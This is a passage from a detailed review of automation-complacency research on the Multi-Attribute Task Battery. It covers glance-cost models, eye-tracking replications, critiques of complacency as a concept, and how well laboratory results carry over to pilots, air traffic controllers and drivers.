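Whether 30 seconds is too long depends on how much a glance and a miss each hurt performance. At high reliability, a ten-minute block has two automation failures of up to 10 seconds each, so a failure is present for at most 20 of the 600 seconds. A single glance therefore has about a 1 in 30 chance of catching one, and is worth making only if a miss hurts performance more than 30 times as much as a glance does.

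Suppose a participant loses one point for each glance because tracking gets worse while they look away. The table shows the average number of points lost in a high-reliability block under two penalties for a miss.

| Glance every | Glances | Average misses | Total cost if a miss costs 20 points | Total cost if a miss costs 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 12 seconds | 50 | 0.33 | 57 | 83 |
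| 30 seconds | 20 | 1.33 | 47 | 153 |
| Never | 0 | 2 | 40 | 200 |

If the penalty for a miss is 20 points, a participant who glances at the gauges every 30 seconds does better than one who glances every 12, and one who ignores them does best. If the penalty is 100 points, the order reverses. The battery does not set a penalty for misses, and participants usually have no points to lose.

In this simple model, the best choice is always to glance every 10 seconds or never, because every glance harms tracking by the same amount. In practice, a second glance soon after the first probably does more harm, since the participant has had no time to bring the target back to the center. If so, the best choice could be to glance at some interval longer than 10 seconds.

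Some evidence suggests that glances took little away from the other tasks. In the 1993 experiment, the variable group caught far more failures than the constant group without doing significantly worse at tracking or fuel management. If looking more often really had no drawback, the constant group had little to gain from looking less. But with groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed the effect on tracking error of spending three seconds a minute on glances, and it did not measure how much extra effort the variable group made.

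### What eye tracking added

The 1993 team watched participants' eyes only informally, on video, and saw no major difference between the groups. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, repeated the experiment with an eye tracker that recorded gaze 30 times a second. They used the 1993 data to set the sample size at 24 and assigned six people to each of four groups: constant high reliability, constant low reliability, variable reliability starting high, and variable reliability starting low. Participants trained for ten minutes and then completed the usual 12 blocks. After each 30-minute session, they rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in doing each task themselves, on 10-point scales.

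| Measure | Difference between the four groups | Constant high-reliability group |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of automation failures | F = 11.92, p < .001 | Worse than every other group |
| Time between looks at the gauges | F = 34.60, p < .0001 | Longer than in every other group |
| Trust in the automation | F = 1.19, not significant | No clear difference |
| Confidence in monitoring the gauges | F = 2.88, p = .06 | Lowest |
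| Tracking | F = 1.27, not significant | No clear difference |
| Fuel management | F = 0.42, not significant | No clear difference |

People with constantly reliable automation looked at the gauges less often and missed more failures. Across all groups, longer gaps between looks were associated with lower detection (r = −.57). The correlation uses 189 observations, but 24 people in 12 blocks would give 288, so about a third of the gaze data seems to be missing. The observations also include several blocks per person, so the correlation is less certain than its p-value (below .01) suggests.

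This group had fewer failures to find, but that does not fully explain its poor detection. Bagheri and Jamieson compared the group with the variable groups in high-reliability blocks only, where everyone had two failures to find, and the variable groups still did much better (F = 21.89, p < .001). But the variable groups had more reason to keep looking, because they also worked through blocks with seven failures and nobody told them when reliability had changed.

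In 1993, the constant low-reliability group detected failures about as poorly as the constant high-reliability group, but in the replication it did about as well as the variable-reliability groups. It did worse than they did in 11 of 12 low-reliability blocks, though not significantly, so a moderate difference could still exist. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that the procedures differed, because some details of the original were not readily available to them. The instructions may have been one difference, since Bagheri and Jamieson describe the three tasks as equally important, whereas the 1993 participants were told to concentrate on tracking and fuel.

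Bagheri and Jamieson doubted that the constant high group was complacent, despite its longer gaps between looks. The gaps grew over the first three blocks but then shrank toward those of the other groups, a change that detection rates alone did not show. If long experience of reliable automation makes people complacent, the gaps should have kept growing.

This is good evidence that complacency doesn't grow steadily, but weaker evidence that participants were never complacent. People could become complacent within half an hour and then partly recover, perhaps because practice at tracking leaves them more time to look at the other tasks. Bagheri and Jamieson suggest another reason for the recovery. Participants knew the automation was imperfect but found few failures, so they may have lost confidence in their own monitoring and started checking more.

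### What trust ratings can show

Bagheri and Jamieson also argued that the constant high group did not overtrust the automation, because its trust ratings were no higher than those of the other groups. But the test had a power of only about 0.3, so it would probably have missed a real difference. Individual ratings fit the complacency account better, since people who trusted the automation more had longer gaps between looks (r = .34) and detected fewer failures (r = −.39). Bailey and Scerbo later found a similar link between trust and poor monitoring, although missing failures can itself raise trust.

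A trust rating cannot replace a measure of monitoring, because people can trust a system and still check it if a failure would be serious. In a 2026 experiment with the battery, trust ratings did not predict how much people used the automation.

Questionnaires about complacency have a similar limit. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, tested ten new questions on 475 people online. Some were about using automation to reduce workload and others were about monitoring it. Only the monitoring questions were significantly related to how often people said they would check automation in imagined situations (a correlation of .42 in size). This moderate relationship is between two sets of answers, so it does not show how often the same people would look at a gauge while steering.

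Where people look is more direct evidence of complacency than whether they miss a failure. Merritt and colleagues cite a 2005 air traffic study by Metzger and Parasuraman in which people who missed automation errors had looked less at the automated part of the display than people who caught them. But a gaze record doesn't show whether someone who looked at a gauge's pointer noticed that it had shifted, or whether someone who rarely looked should have looked more often.

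### Comparing people with an optimum

Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, also from 2004. Their model uses a cost function to score each way of dividing attention among the tasks. The way with the lowest score is optimal, and the researcher can calculate how far the score for a participant's actual looking exceeds it.

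They found that the best sampling strategy is the same whatever the reliability of the automation, even though a glance at more reliable automation is less likely to reveal a failure. The simple point system above can produce the same result. If the penalty for a miss is 100 points, glancing every 10 seconds is best at both levels of reliability, because the time-out sets how often a person has to look and is the same at both levels. If the penalty is 20 points, the best strategy is never to look when the automation is highly reliable and to look every 10 seconds when it is not. A researcher who uses a model of this kind should therefore report how much the best strategy changes when the penalties change.

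Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to data they describe as previously reported, presumably those from the eye-tracking experiment. Monitoring required more resources when the automation's reliability was constant and high, but it became more efficient over time. They concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring.

Their result also partly supports the opposite conclusion. Moray and Inagaki test for complacency by checking whether people look less often than the optimum. If the optimum is the same for everyone and the constant high group had longer gaps and higher costs, that group probably looked too rarely, at least at first. Its later improvement shows that the problem shrank. Whether looking too rarely for a time counts as complacency depends on whether the word refers to the behavior itself or to a settled attitude behind it.

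The point system also offers an explanation in which nobody looked too rarely. The number of failures in a block determines how much a miss has to cost before a glance is worthwhile:

| Condition | Failures per block | A glance is worthwhile if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Gauges monitored by hand | 16 | 3.75 glances |
| Constant low reliability | 7 | 8.6 glances |
| Variable reliability | 4.5 on average | 13.3 glances |
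| Constant high reliability | 2 | 30 glances |

If participants felt that missing a failure was as bad as making 20 glances, only those with constant high reliability had good reason to neglect the gauges. That matches the pattern of detection in the replication but not in the 1993 experiment, where the constant low group also did badly. Participants would also have had to know roughly how often the automation failed, although they saw only the failures they caught.

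### Complacency as a shift of attention

Parasuraman and Manzey replied to the objection in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They treat complacency as a reallocation of attention. When manual and automated tasks compete, people favor the manual ones, so they may notice automation failures late or not at all. They accept that this strategy can be rational, especially if the automation is very reliable, but on their account it can still count as complacency if it leads people to miss failures.

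This approach judges people against how well they detect malfunctions when they monitor the same gauges by hand under the same load. If they do worse with automation, something about the automation has drawn their attention away. Manual performance is much easier to measure than the ideal glance interval, and the comparison is useful to designers, who need to know that people will miss failures whether or not they are to blame.

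A drop from manual performance is still not evidence of a mistake. When a block contains two failures instead of 16, each glance is one-eighth as likely to reveal one. Someone who considers one miss as bad as making 20 glances should watch the gauges closely when doing the task manually and ignore them when the automation is highly reliable. This person is complacent when judged against manual performance but optimal by Moray and Inagaki's standard.

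If the manual group gets only the failures that the automation would miss, and people still look less when software handles the other malfunctions, the reason cannot be a lower chance of finding a failure. They might trust the software, be following the instruction to concentrate elsewhere, or no longer see watching for its mistakes as their job. These explanations call for different remedies, so it is worth designing the experiment to separate them.

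### Whether complacency is a folk concept

Other critics think the concept would still be flawed with better standards. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use automation complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation that sounds scientific but explains little. They argue that such models replace one label with another, cannot be proved wrong, and are easily applied to situations they were never meant to describe.

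The criticism about relabeling is partly fair, since many definitions of complacency just name another state of mind that is about as hard to measure. Saying that a participant missed a gauge failure through overconfidence adds little to saying that they were complacent. It is more informative to describe what the participant did, for example that they looked at the gauges every 30 seconds, for half a second each time, and did not look at all during the failure.

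An investigator who infers complacency from an error and then uses complacency to explain that error can never be proved wrong. Merritt and colleagues call this reasoning somewhat circular. Laboratory predictions are easier to disprove. In 1989 Thackray and Touchstone expected students with an automated aid to miss more aircraft conflicts, but the students did not. A prediction that people will look at automated gauges less often than at manual ones, with the same failures in both cases, could also prove false. The concept risks becoming unfalsifiable only when researchers respond to every failed prediction by adding another condition, such as a second task or a longer session.

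Accident investigation provides clear examples of overgeneralization. Aerossurance describes a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch on track workers and moving trains, in which "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common category in accidents and incidents since 2005, appearing in 75% of them. In one near miss, near Doncaster in 2015, a team walked back along the track without having trains stopped, as they had done earlier that day without trouble. All of them agreed that complacency was a factor, but they had no automated system to monitor, so results from the battery have very little bearing on an event like this.

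Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers study the characteristics of performance and pay less attention to uncertain states of mind. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens disagreed in a 2008 reply. They argued that situation awareness, mental workload and trust are scientific concepts supported by many experiments. They also argued that researchers can measure these concepts through behavior, physiology and ratings, and can distinguish them from performance.

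That last argument is weaker for complacency, because the usual definition includes poor performance. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by measuring looking and detection separately and testing whether one predicts the other.

The disagreement has continued in a broader form. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that the field treats variation in human performance as a liability, although systems depend on it to cope with situations their designers did not foresee. They also cite psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that organizations install automation because it is more reliable than people and then ask people to make sure it works. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) include complacency among the hidden states that engineers use to predict human performance. They acknowledge that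 such states have a "controversial status" and are hard to define or measure, but consider them useful for designing and checking systems. An engineer can accept that view and still ask for evidence that a complacency variable predicts missed failures better than a record of where people look.

### What a study has to record

The evidence a study needs depends on which claim the researcher wants to make.

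| Claim | What to record |
|---|---|
| People missed more failures in one condition than in another | Detection rates and false alarms, with the same failures and time-outs in both |
| They looked at the gauges less | The time between looks and the length of each look, block by block |
| They looked without recognizing the failure | Whether they looked at the failed gauge before it reset, and how often a group monitoring by hand recognizes the same shift |
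| The automation reduced their monitoring | Gaze and detection in a manual group with the same tasks, instructions and number of failures |
| They trusted the automation too much | Trust, and estimates of how often it fails, collected before the failure and compared with its actual record |
| They monitored less than they should have | The costs of a miss and of looking away, the best interval under those costs, and how often people actually looked |

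Most complacency experiments with the battery support the claim about missed failures, and those with a suitable manual group also provide evidence about the effect of automation. Bagheri and Jamieson's data support the claim about looking. With an eye tracker, a researcher can also sort missed failures by whether the participant looked at the gauge during the failure's 10 seconds. If most misses happen without a look, the remedy is to get people to check more often, but a clearer gauge may help more if many happen despite a look.

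Showing that people monitored less than they should have takes the most preparation, because the experimenter has to set the penalties. Participants could lose one point for each second that the target is outside the rectangle and 20 points for each missed failure. In a preliminary session, a tone could signal when to glance at the gauges, so that the researcher can measure how much time outside the rectangle each glance adds. If a glance adds half a second, a miss is as bad as 40 glances. That is more than the 30 needed to make looking worthwhile at high reliability, so a participant who glances every 30 seconds is looking too rarely. Participants would need to know the points and roughly how many failures to expect. Otherwise, they could be making the best choice given what they know.

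## How far the battery resembles real supervisory work

People have missed two-thirds of automation failures on the battery. Whether pilots or air traffic controllers would do the same depends on the battery's ecological validity, which is how closely it represents the real work about which researchers draw conclusions. Researchers who use the battery regularly accept that the match is imperfect. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army study of 17 aviators, describes the battery as a validated simulation that does not fully reproduce the complexity of real aviation.

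In the laboratory, people detect fewer problems when software takes over the gauges. Each difference between the battery and real work could make this drop larger or smaller than it would be on the job, or could mean that the lapses in the laboratory and on the job are different kinds of failure.

### How often automation fails

Craig estimated in 1984 that in some inspection jobs a critical signal appears about once every two weeks, or 80 working hours. In the standard experiment, a participant with highly reliable automation faces a failure every five minutes, about 960 times as often.

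The failures that matter most in air traffic control are rarer still. In *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, the conference proceedings edited by Scerbo and Mouloua (1998), Christopher Wickens noted that the North American system coordinated roughly 60 million takeoffs and landings a year, and that no death in a mid-air collision had been directly associated with it in 40 years. This record doesn't show how often the equipment fails, because accidents are much rarer than equipment failures. But a controller could easily work a whole career without meeting the failure that designers worry about most. Wickens called for more research on how people respond to infrequent events.

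Frequent failures probably make the effect smaller in the laboratory than in real work, because each failure a participant catches is a reminder to keep checking. Experiments with only one failure address this problem best, and busy participants still missed that failure. Even those participants had less time to get used to the automation than a controller has, and anyone who volunteers for an experiment expects something to happen.

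### What happens to a fault that nobody notices

In the standard experiment, a missed malfunction affects nothing else and disappears after 10 seconds. Many real faults persist until someone deals with them, and some affect other parts of the system. An aircraft losing fuel from one wing becomes harder to keep level, so a pilot who never looks at the fuel gauges may still discover the leak through the controls, unless the autopilot is correcting for it.

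How long malfunctions last could by itself change the results greatly. Someone who glances at the gauges every 30 seconds catches only a third of malfunctions that last 10 seconds. If the same malfunctions lasted until someone corrected them, that person would catch them all, on average 15 seconds after they began. The battery therefore counts as misses some events that would only be delays in a real system, which makes the effect too large. A 15-second delay hardly matters with a slow fuel leak, but it could be fatal in a car about to hit another.

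Faults that spread have a less predictable effect. They provide extra clues, which should help people notice them, but they also create extra work just when people need time to think. The battery's tasks are independent, so faults don't spread between them. This makes the battery different from real work, but not clearly easier or harder. One argument for independent tasks is that they make the scores much easier to interpret.

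### Finding the cause

A participant who sees a shifted pointer on the third gauge resolves the problem by pressing F3. At work, people often have to do more than notice a problem. Brookhuis, de Waard and Janssen (2001), in *Behavioural impacts of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, point out that people who monitor several functions also have to work out where a malfunction comes from, which might take many seconds. They also repeat Lisanne Bainbridge's argument that automation handles normal conditions and leaves the abnormal ones to people, who then need to do something unusual even though automation has limited their experience.

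Faults also vary in how easy they are to recognize. Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, studied how pilots responded to eight autopilot malfunctions. Some were obvious almost at once, such as a runaway pitch trim, which keeps pushing the aircraft's nose up or down. Others were subtler, such as a slowly drifting pitch sensor. A malfunction in the task battery is as sudden as the obvious autopilot faults, but participants cannot feel it and have to be looking at the right gauge to notice it.

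The battery does not require diagnosis, so it underestimates how much automation harms recovery from a fault. Someone who notices a fault late also has less time to find its cause. It is less certain whether the battery underestimates or overestimates the harm to detection alone. People detect most malfunctions on the battery when they monitor the gauges manually, so automation can make their detection much worse. However, van den Eijkel (2025) reports that flying by hand does not necessarily improve detection of problems that the displays do not indicate. Automation may harm detection of such problems less than the battery suggests, because people would have missed many of them anyway.

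Van den Eijkel's results also support back-driven controls, which move when the autopilot steers and let pilots feel what it is doing. The battery's joystick does not move when software takes over the tracking, so participants lack this cue, which some aircraft provide.

### What a miss costs

*Enhancing a Piloting Task Simulator with Real-time Performance Feedback* (Novstrup, Tynan and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest complaint about the lack of consequences. Novstrup and colleagues used the Air Force version of the battery to study how the body responds to mental workload, and found that participants were largely unaware of how well they were doing. Participants who saw a gauge return to normal might not know whether the automation had corrected it or the time had run out. Novstrup and colleagues argue that people can easily ignore a task if nobody announces their errors and the errors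 have no consequences for them. They also cite evidence that people react less strongly to simulated work than to real work.

The laboratory effect is probably larger than the effect in real work, since a pilot has much better reasons than a student to check an engine gauge. But a pilot who watches the engines and neglects the flight path also takes a greater risk than a student does. The best rate of checking depends on how the two risks compare, so if real work multiplies both by the same factor, the best way to divide attention stays the same. Higher stakes would still give people a reason to try harder overall, which might matter more than any change in how they divide their attention.

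### Who takes part, and for how long

A student who has practiced for ten minutes needs a lot of attention to keep the target in the rectangle. Experienced pilots find routine flying much easier and should have more attention to spare, so testing beginners probably exaggerates the effect. Testing pilots on the battery only partly solves this problem, because the tasks are new to them too. The aviators in the Army study had an average of 2,188 flight hours, but those with more hours did not score significantly better on the battery. With only 17 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about .63 or stronger, so experience could still help moderately.

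The short sessions could bias the results either way. Bailey and Scerbo found that monitoring got worse as people gained experience with reliable automation, which suggests that two hours may be too short to show the full effect. But in Bagheri and Jamieson's eye-tracking experiment, the gaps between looks at the gauges grew for half an hour and then shrank. People who work with a system for years might become much more careless than laboratory participants, or they might learn when to watch it.

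### Working alone, without a choice

Airline pilots work in pairs, while participants in the battery work alone. If two people each had a 33% chance of catching a failure, as under constant reliability, and monitored independently, at least one would catch it about 55% of the time (1 − 0.67 × 0.67). If each had an 82% chance, as under variable reliability, the figure would be 97%. The pair would miss fewer failures in both conditions, and the difference between the conditions would shrink from 49 points to 42.

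Members of a real crew are unlikely to be this independent of each other. They use the same displays, hear the same alerts and may each assume that the other is watching. Experiments on cockpit automation have found that two-person crews also miss events that the automation does not flag. Testing people individually therefore probably overstates the effect, but by less than the calculation suggests.

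The experimenter also decides which tasks the software handles and when, whereas pilots often decide for themselves. If pilots keep control of whatever worries them, the standard experiment overstates the effect by forcing them to hand those tasks over. If they turn to automation mainly when they are overloaded and have the least time to supervise it, the experiment understates the effect.

### Pilots and controllers

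In 1998, Singh, Parasuraman and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on using students by comparing pilots with non-pilots on the battery. The pilots also monitored poorly when the automation's reliability was constant. Flying experience therefore does not remove the effect, at least on gauges that the pilots had never used in an aircraft.

In 2001, Galster and Parasuraman also made the automation more realistic. They tested pilots qualified to fly by instruments, who did several flight tasks in a simulation. For some of the testing, the pilots had an engine-indicating and crew-alerting system, which is real cockpit equipment that monitors the engines and announces faults. They detected fewer engine malfunctions with the system than when they monitored the engines themselves. This is stronger evidence about aviation than the 1998 comparison, because the pilots were supervising a kind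 of automation they might use in flight.

Four years later, Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced air traffic controllers with a conflict probe, software that projects flight paths and warns when two aircraft will come too close. The controllers performed better and had a lower workload when the probe was reliable. When it failed to warn of a conflict, they were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the probe. The controllers who missed the conflict had looked less at the relevant part of the display. Thackray and Touchstone could not have found this drop in detection in their 1982 study of controllers, because their computer never failed.

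These experiments suggest that skilled people are vulnerable too. But Parasuraman was an author of all three and led the original 1993 experiment, so results from unrelated laboratories are especially valuable.

### Drivers on an automated highway

Some of the best independent evidence comes from a Dutch study, *Driver behavior in an emergency situation in the automated highway system* (de Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues, 1999), which tested 20 people in a driving simulator. Participants drove an ordinary car and also rode in an automated one. The simulated highway controlled the automated car's speed and steering, and the car was either at the head of a line of cars or 0.25 or 1 second behind the car in front. At 100 km/h, 0.25 seconds is a gap of about seven meters.

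In the emergency, another car merged just ahead and the automated car's front sensor failed to detect it. Unless the driver took over, the gap would shrink to 10 centimeters. Only half of the participants took over. De Waard and Brookhuis report in their chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's proceedings that no alarm sounded, and the only signs of the failure were that a dashboard light went out and the car did not react. Drivers could take over only by pressing the brake.

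According to the chapter, another 14% of drivers responded very late, which cannot be a whole number of people out of 20. The only group of 20 or fewer that fits both percentages is 14 drivers, of whom seven did not respond and two were late, so some participants may be missing from the emergency data. If seven of 14 drivers did not respond, the 95% interval for that share is about 27% to 73%.

The driving result differs from the battery's in more than the realism of the setting. Half the drivers failed to act even though they had almost nothing else to do. On the battery, people who had only the gauges to supervise caught nearly all the failures, so competition from other tasks seems to be essential to the battery's result.

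Many of these drivers may also have noticed the problem. Their heart rates changed when the emergency began, which de Waard and Brookhuis interpreted as surprise, and many said afterward that they were surprised the system had not reacted. They may have seen the other car and waited for the automation to brake. Waiting is a different failure of supervision from not looking, but the battery cannot distinguish between them because it records only key presses.

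The highway experiment also lacks a comparison with people who faced the same emergency while driving by hand. Desmond, Hancock and Monette came closer to this comparison in a Minnesota experiment described in the same chapter. Drivers completed one automated and one manual ride of 40 minutes each. In the automated ride, the system failed and let the car drift toward the edge of the road. In the manual ride, gusts of wind pushed the car in a similar way. Drivers recovered less well after the automation failures, although the experimenters had told them such events could happen.

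Partial automation may leave drivers better prepared. In a 1997 study by Stanton and colleagues, eight of 12 drivers braked or steered effectively when an adaptive cruise control failed. They had been steering the whole time, so they were already watching the road. This is a better result than on the automated highway, but with so few drivers the difference could easily be due to chance.

Automation can also affect tasks it does not take over. According to Brookhuis and colleagues, a 1995 study by Ward and colleagues found that drivers with intelligent cruise control kept poor lane position and failed to yield to other traffic more often than drivers without it. On the battery, by contrast, people usually do better at their remaining tasks when software takes one over. Perhaps the drivers relaxed because they had help, while the battery's participants still had plenty of other work to do.

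### Aviators who could choose what to automate

Ranes and colleagues let their 17 Army aviators switch on automation for any of the four tasks at any time. The software prompted them to do so if their performance on a task fell too low. The aviators had an average age of 39, and 16 were men. Each completed four trials of about five minutes with all four tasks, and the task load changed repeatedly within each trial. The automation was nominally 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. The aviators rated their general tendency to trust automation beforehand and their trust in this automation after every trial.

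Across the 68 trials, the aviators were much more willing to hand over some tasks than others.

| Task | Trials in which aviators switched on the automation unprompted | Share of all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Resource management | 59 | 87% |
| Tracking | 51 | 75% |
| Communications | 25 | 37% |
| System monitoring | 24 | 35% |

The aviators chose roughly the opposite division of work from the one used in most complacency experiments. The standard arrangement is therefore a poor model of how skilled people divide up work when they have a choice. This doesn't invalidate the experiments, since real equipment often monitors engines whether or not the pilot asks it to. The Army's version also replaces the gauges with lights, which may have given the aviators less reason to automate system monitoring.

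Neither reliability nor trust predicted how long the aviators used the automation. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels of reliability were good enough for people with four tasks to manage. The aviators may instead have been unable to tell the two levels apart. The researchers created the levels by adjusting the software's response times and performance limits, and five minutes may be too short to notice the difference. Asking the aviators to estimate the reliability after each trial would help show which explanation is right.

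The trust result also does not show that trust has no influence. General trust has only one value per person, so the test of whether it predicts use depends on 17 data points. Aviators who were more trusting in general did give higher ratings after the trials, but this relationship was only just significant (p = .047).

Workload had a clearer effect. When aviators accepted a prompt to automate a task, their average workload rating was 20.8, compared with 15.9 when they did not. This supports the concern that people hand tasks to automation when they are busiest, and so least able to check what it does. Aviators also left the automation on longer when they had switched it on themselves.

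A 10-point increase in the percentage of time spent using automation was associated with a 1.06-point increase in the task score, so going from no automation to constant automation would correspond to a gain of about 11 points. Part of that gain may reflect the software's performance rather than the aviators', if the score includes the tasks that were automated. Workload ratings did not fall as use increased (p = .957), and Ranes and colleagues think this is because the aviators kept monitoring the automation. The researchers recorded eye movements, which could test that idea, but did not analyze them in this study.

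The study therefore provides useful evidence about when skilled people choose automation, but very little about how often they miss its failures. Its short trials particularly limit the evidence on missed failures, because the effect in the 1993 experiment took about 20 minutes to appear.

### Building more realism into the battery

Several groups have modified the battery to remove some of these differences. Each change makes it harder to tell why a participant missed a failure.

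*Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* makes the most thorough attempt to connect the tasks causally, linking the gauges and lights to the pumps and the autopilot. In its version, the autopilot also disengaged if radio messages showed that several other aircraft were nearby, which gave participants a reason to listen to messages they would normally ignore. The consequences followed after a delay of either 2 to 5 seconds or 12 to 15 seconds. Participants lost money for every second that anything was out of range.

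The 31 participants, aged 20 to 38, each received a different sequence of events. This suited a study meant to predict awareness from physiological signals, but a complacency study would need the same failures in every group. The experimenters also paused the 24-minute simulation 12 times, asked 18 questions about its state each time, and paid for correct answers. Expecting these questions gave participants an unusually good reason to watch the displays.

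Researchers who link the tasks also have to decide whether participants' actions really determine the consequences. If a pump fails only when the participant neglects its gauge, careless participants soon have more work than careful ones, and the experimenter no longer controls workload. A scripted failure gives everyone the same work, but participants may discover that correcting the gauge makes no difference. The 2025 study apparently used consequences calculated in advance, which keeps the events under control but makes them somewhat less realistic.

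Novstrup and colleagues added a chime for correct responses and a buzzer for errors. If a participant missed a gauge, a voice also said "gauges." Errors could also bring a brief electric shock, at most one in any 20 seconds, which the team adjusted for each person to be unpleasant but not painful. In the group's earlier experiments, the threat of shocks made participants more concerned about their performance and increased their skin conductance, a sign of arousal. This suggests that the punishment made the task feel more serious, but not that it would help people catch automation failures.

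For a complacency study, the voice is a bigger problem than the shocks because it tells participants that the automation has just failed and that they missed it. Shocks for missed gauges would also make punishment depend on the automation's reliability. Someone who ignored the gauges could receive up to seven shocks per block with low-reliability automation but only two with high-reliability automation. It would be less intrusive to tell participants beforehand that each miss will reduce their payment, and to give them the total only at the end.

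Novstrup and colleagues also dropped the fuel task so that participants could reach a higher standard in one visit, and developed a way to adjust the difficulty to each person's performance. Both changes make sense in a study of physiological responses. In a complacency study, however, dropping the fuel task removes some of the competition for attention, and adjusting the difficulty could hide neglect of the manual tasks by making them easier.

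Supervisors in places such as nuclear power plants have to move around, so Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020), in *SAHRTA*, put each task on its own monitor. Participants could see no more than two tasks at once and had to walk between monitors. They also had to answer radio messages aloud. Eighteen people worked for 52.5 minutes as the workload changed. Ten had no help, and eight used software that adapted to their workload by automating tasks, changing how they interacted with the system, or both. The adaptive software improved overall performance, but only eight people used it, across three versions, so the study provides little evidence about which kind of help was best.

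Separate workstations would make monitoring easier to observe, because participants would have to walk to the gauges rather than glance sideways at them, and the experimenter could see this from across the room. But with a 10-second time-out, some participants would miss a failure because they were too far away to respond in time, so the detection rate would depend partly on the layout of the room. In the version by Heard and colleagues, an icon beside a task could also turn red when a value was out of range. A complacency study would have to switch off this alert.

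Putting money at stake is probably the best of these additions for most complacency studies, because it can give misses a consequence without changing the display or the events. Causal links are more useful for studying how people diagnose faults, and separate workstations suit research on jobs that involve moving between control panels.

### Whether the effect exists and how large it is

Studies that didn't use the battery have also found evidence that automation can make people worse at handling its failures. They tested pilots with an engine-alerting system, air traffic controllers with a conflict probe, and drivers in simulators. Researchers in the Netherlands and Minnesota obtained the driving results independently of the group that ran the original experiment. The cause may not always be the same. Controllers seem to have looked too little, while some drivers probably saw the danger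 but waited too long to act.

No experiment described here shows that 33% detection on the battery corresponds to any particular detection rate in a cockpit or control room. The percentage depends on the 10-second time-out, the visibility of the pointers and the difficulty of the tracking task, all of which the experimenter chooses. Failures are rarer at work, which should make monitoring worse than on the battery, while persistent faults, higher stakes and a second crew member should make it better. Nobody knows how large these influences are, so there is no basis for assuming they cancel out.

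A direct test would measure the drop in failure detection from manual monitoring to automation twice, once on the battery and once in a realistic simulator, with people from the same profession. It would be expensive. If each person faced only one failure, finding a 30-point difference between the two drops could take nearly 90 people in each of four groups, or about 350 pilots or controllers in all.

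A cheaper approach is to test whether the battery ranks designs correctly. If people catch more failures with one alerting system than with another on the battery, a smaller simulator study can check whether the same is true in the simulator. Designers often need only that ranking, which could hold even if the percentages of failures caught are completely different.
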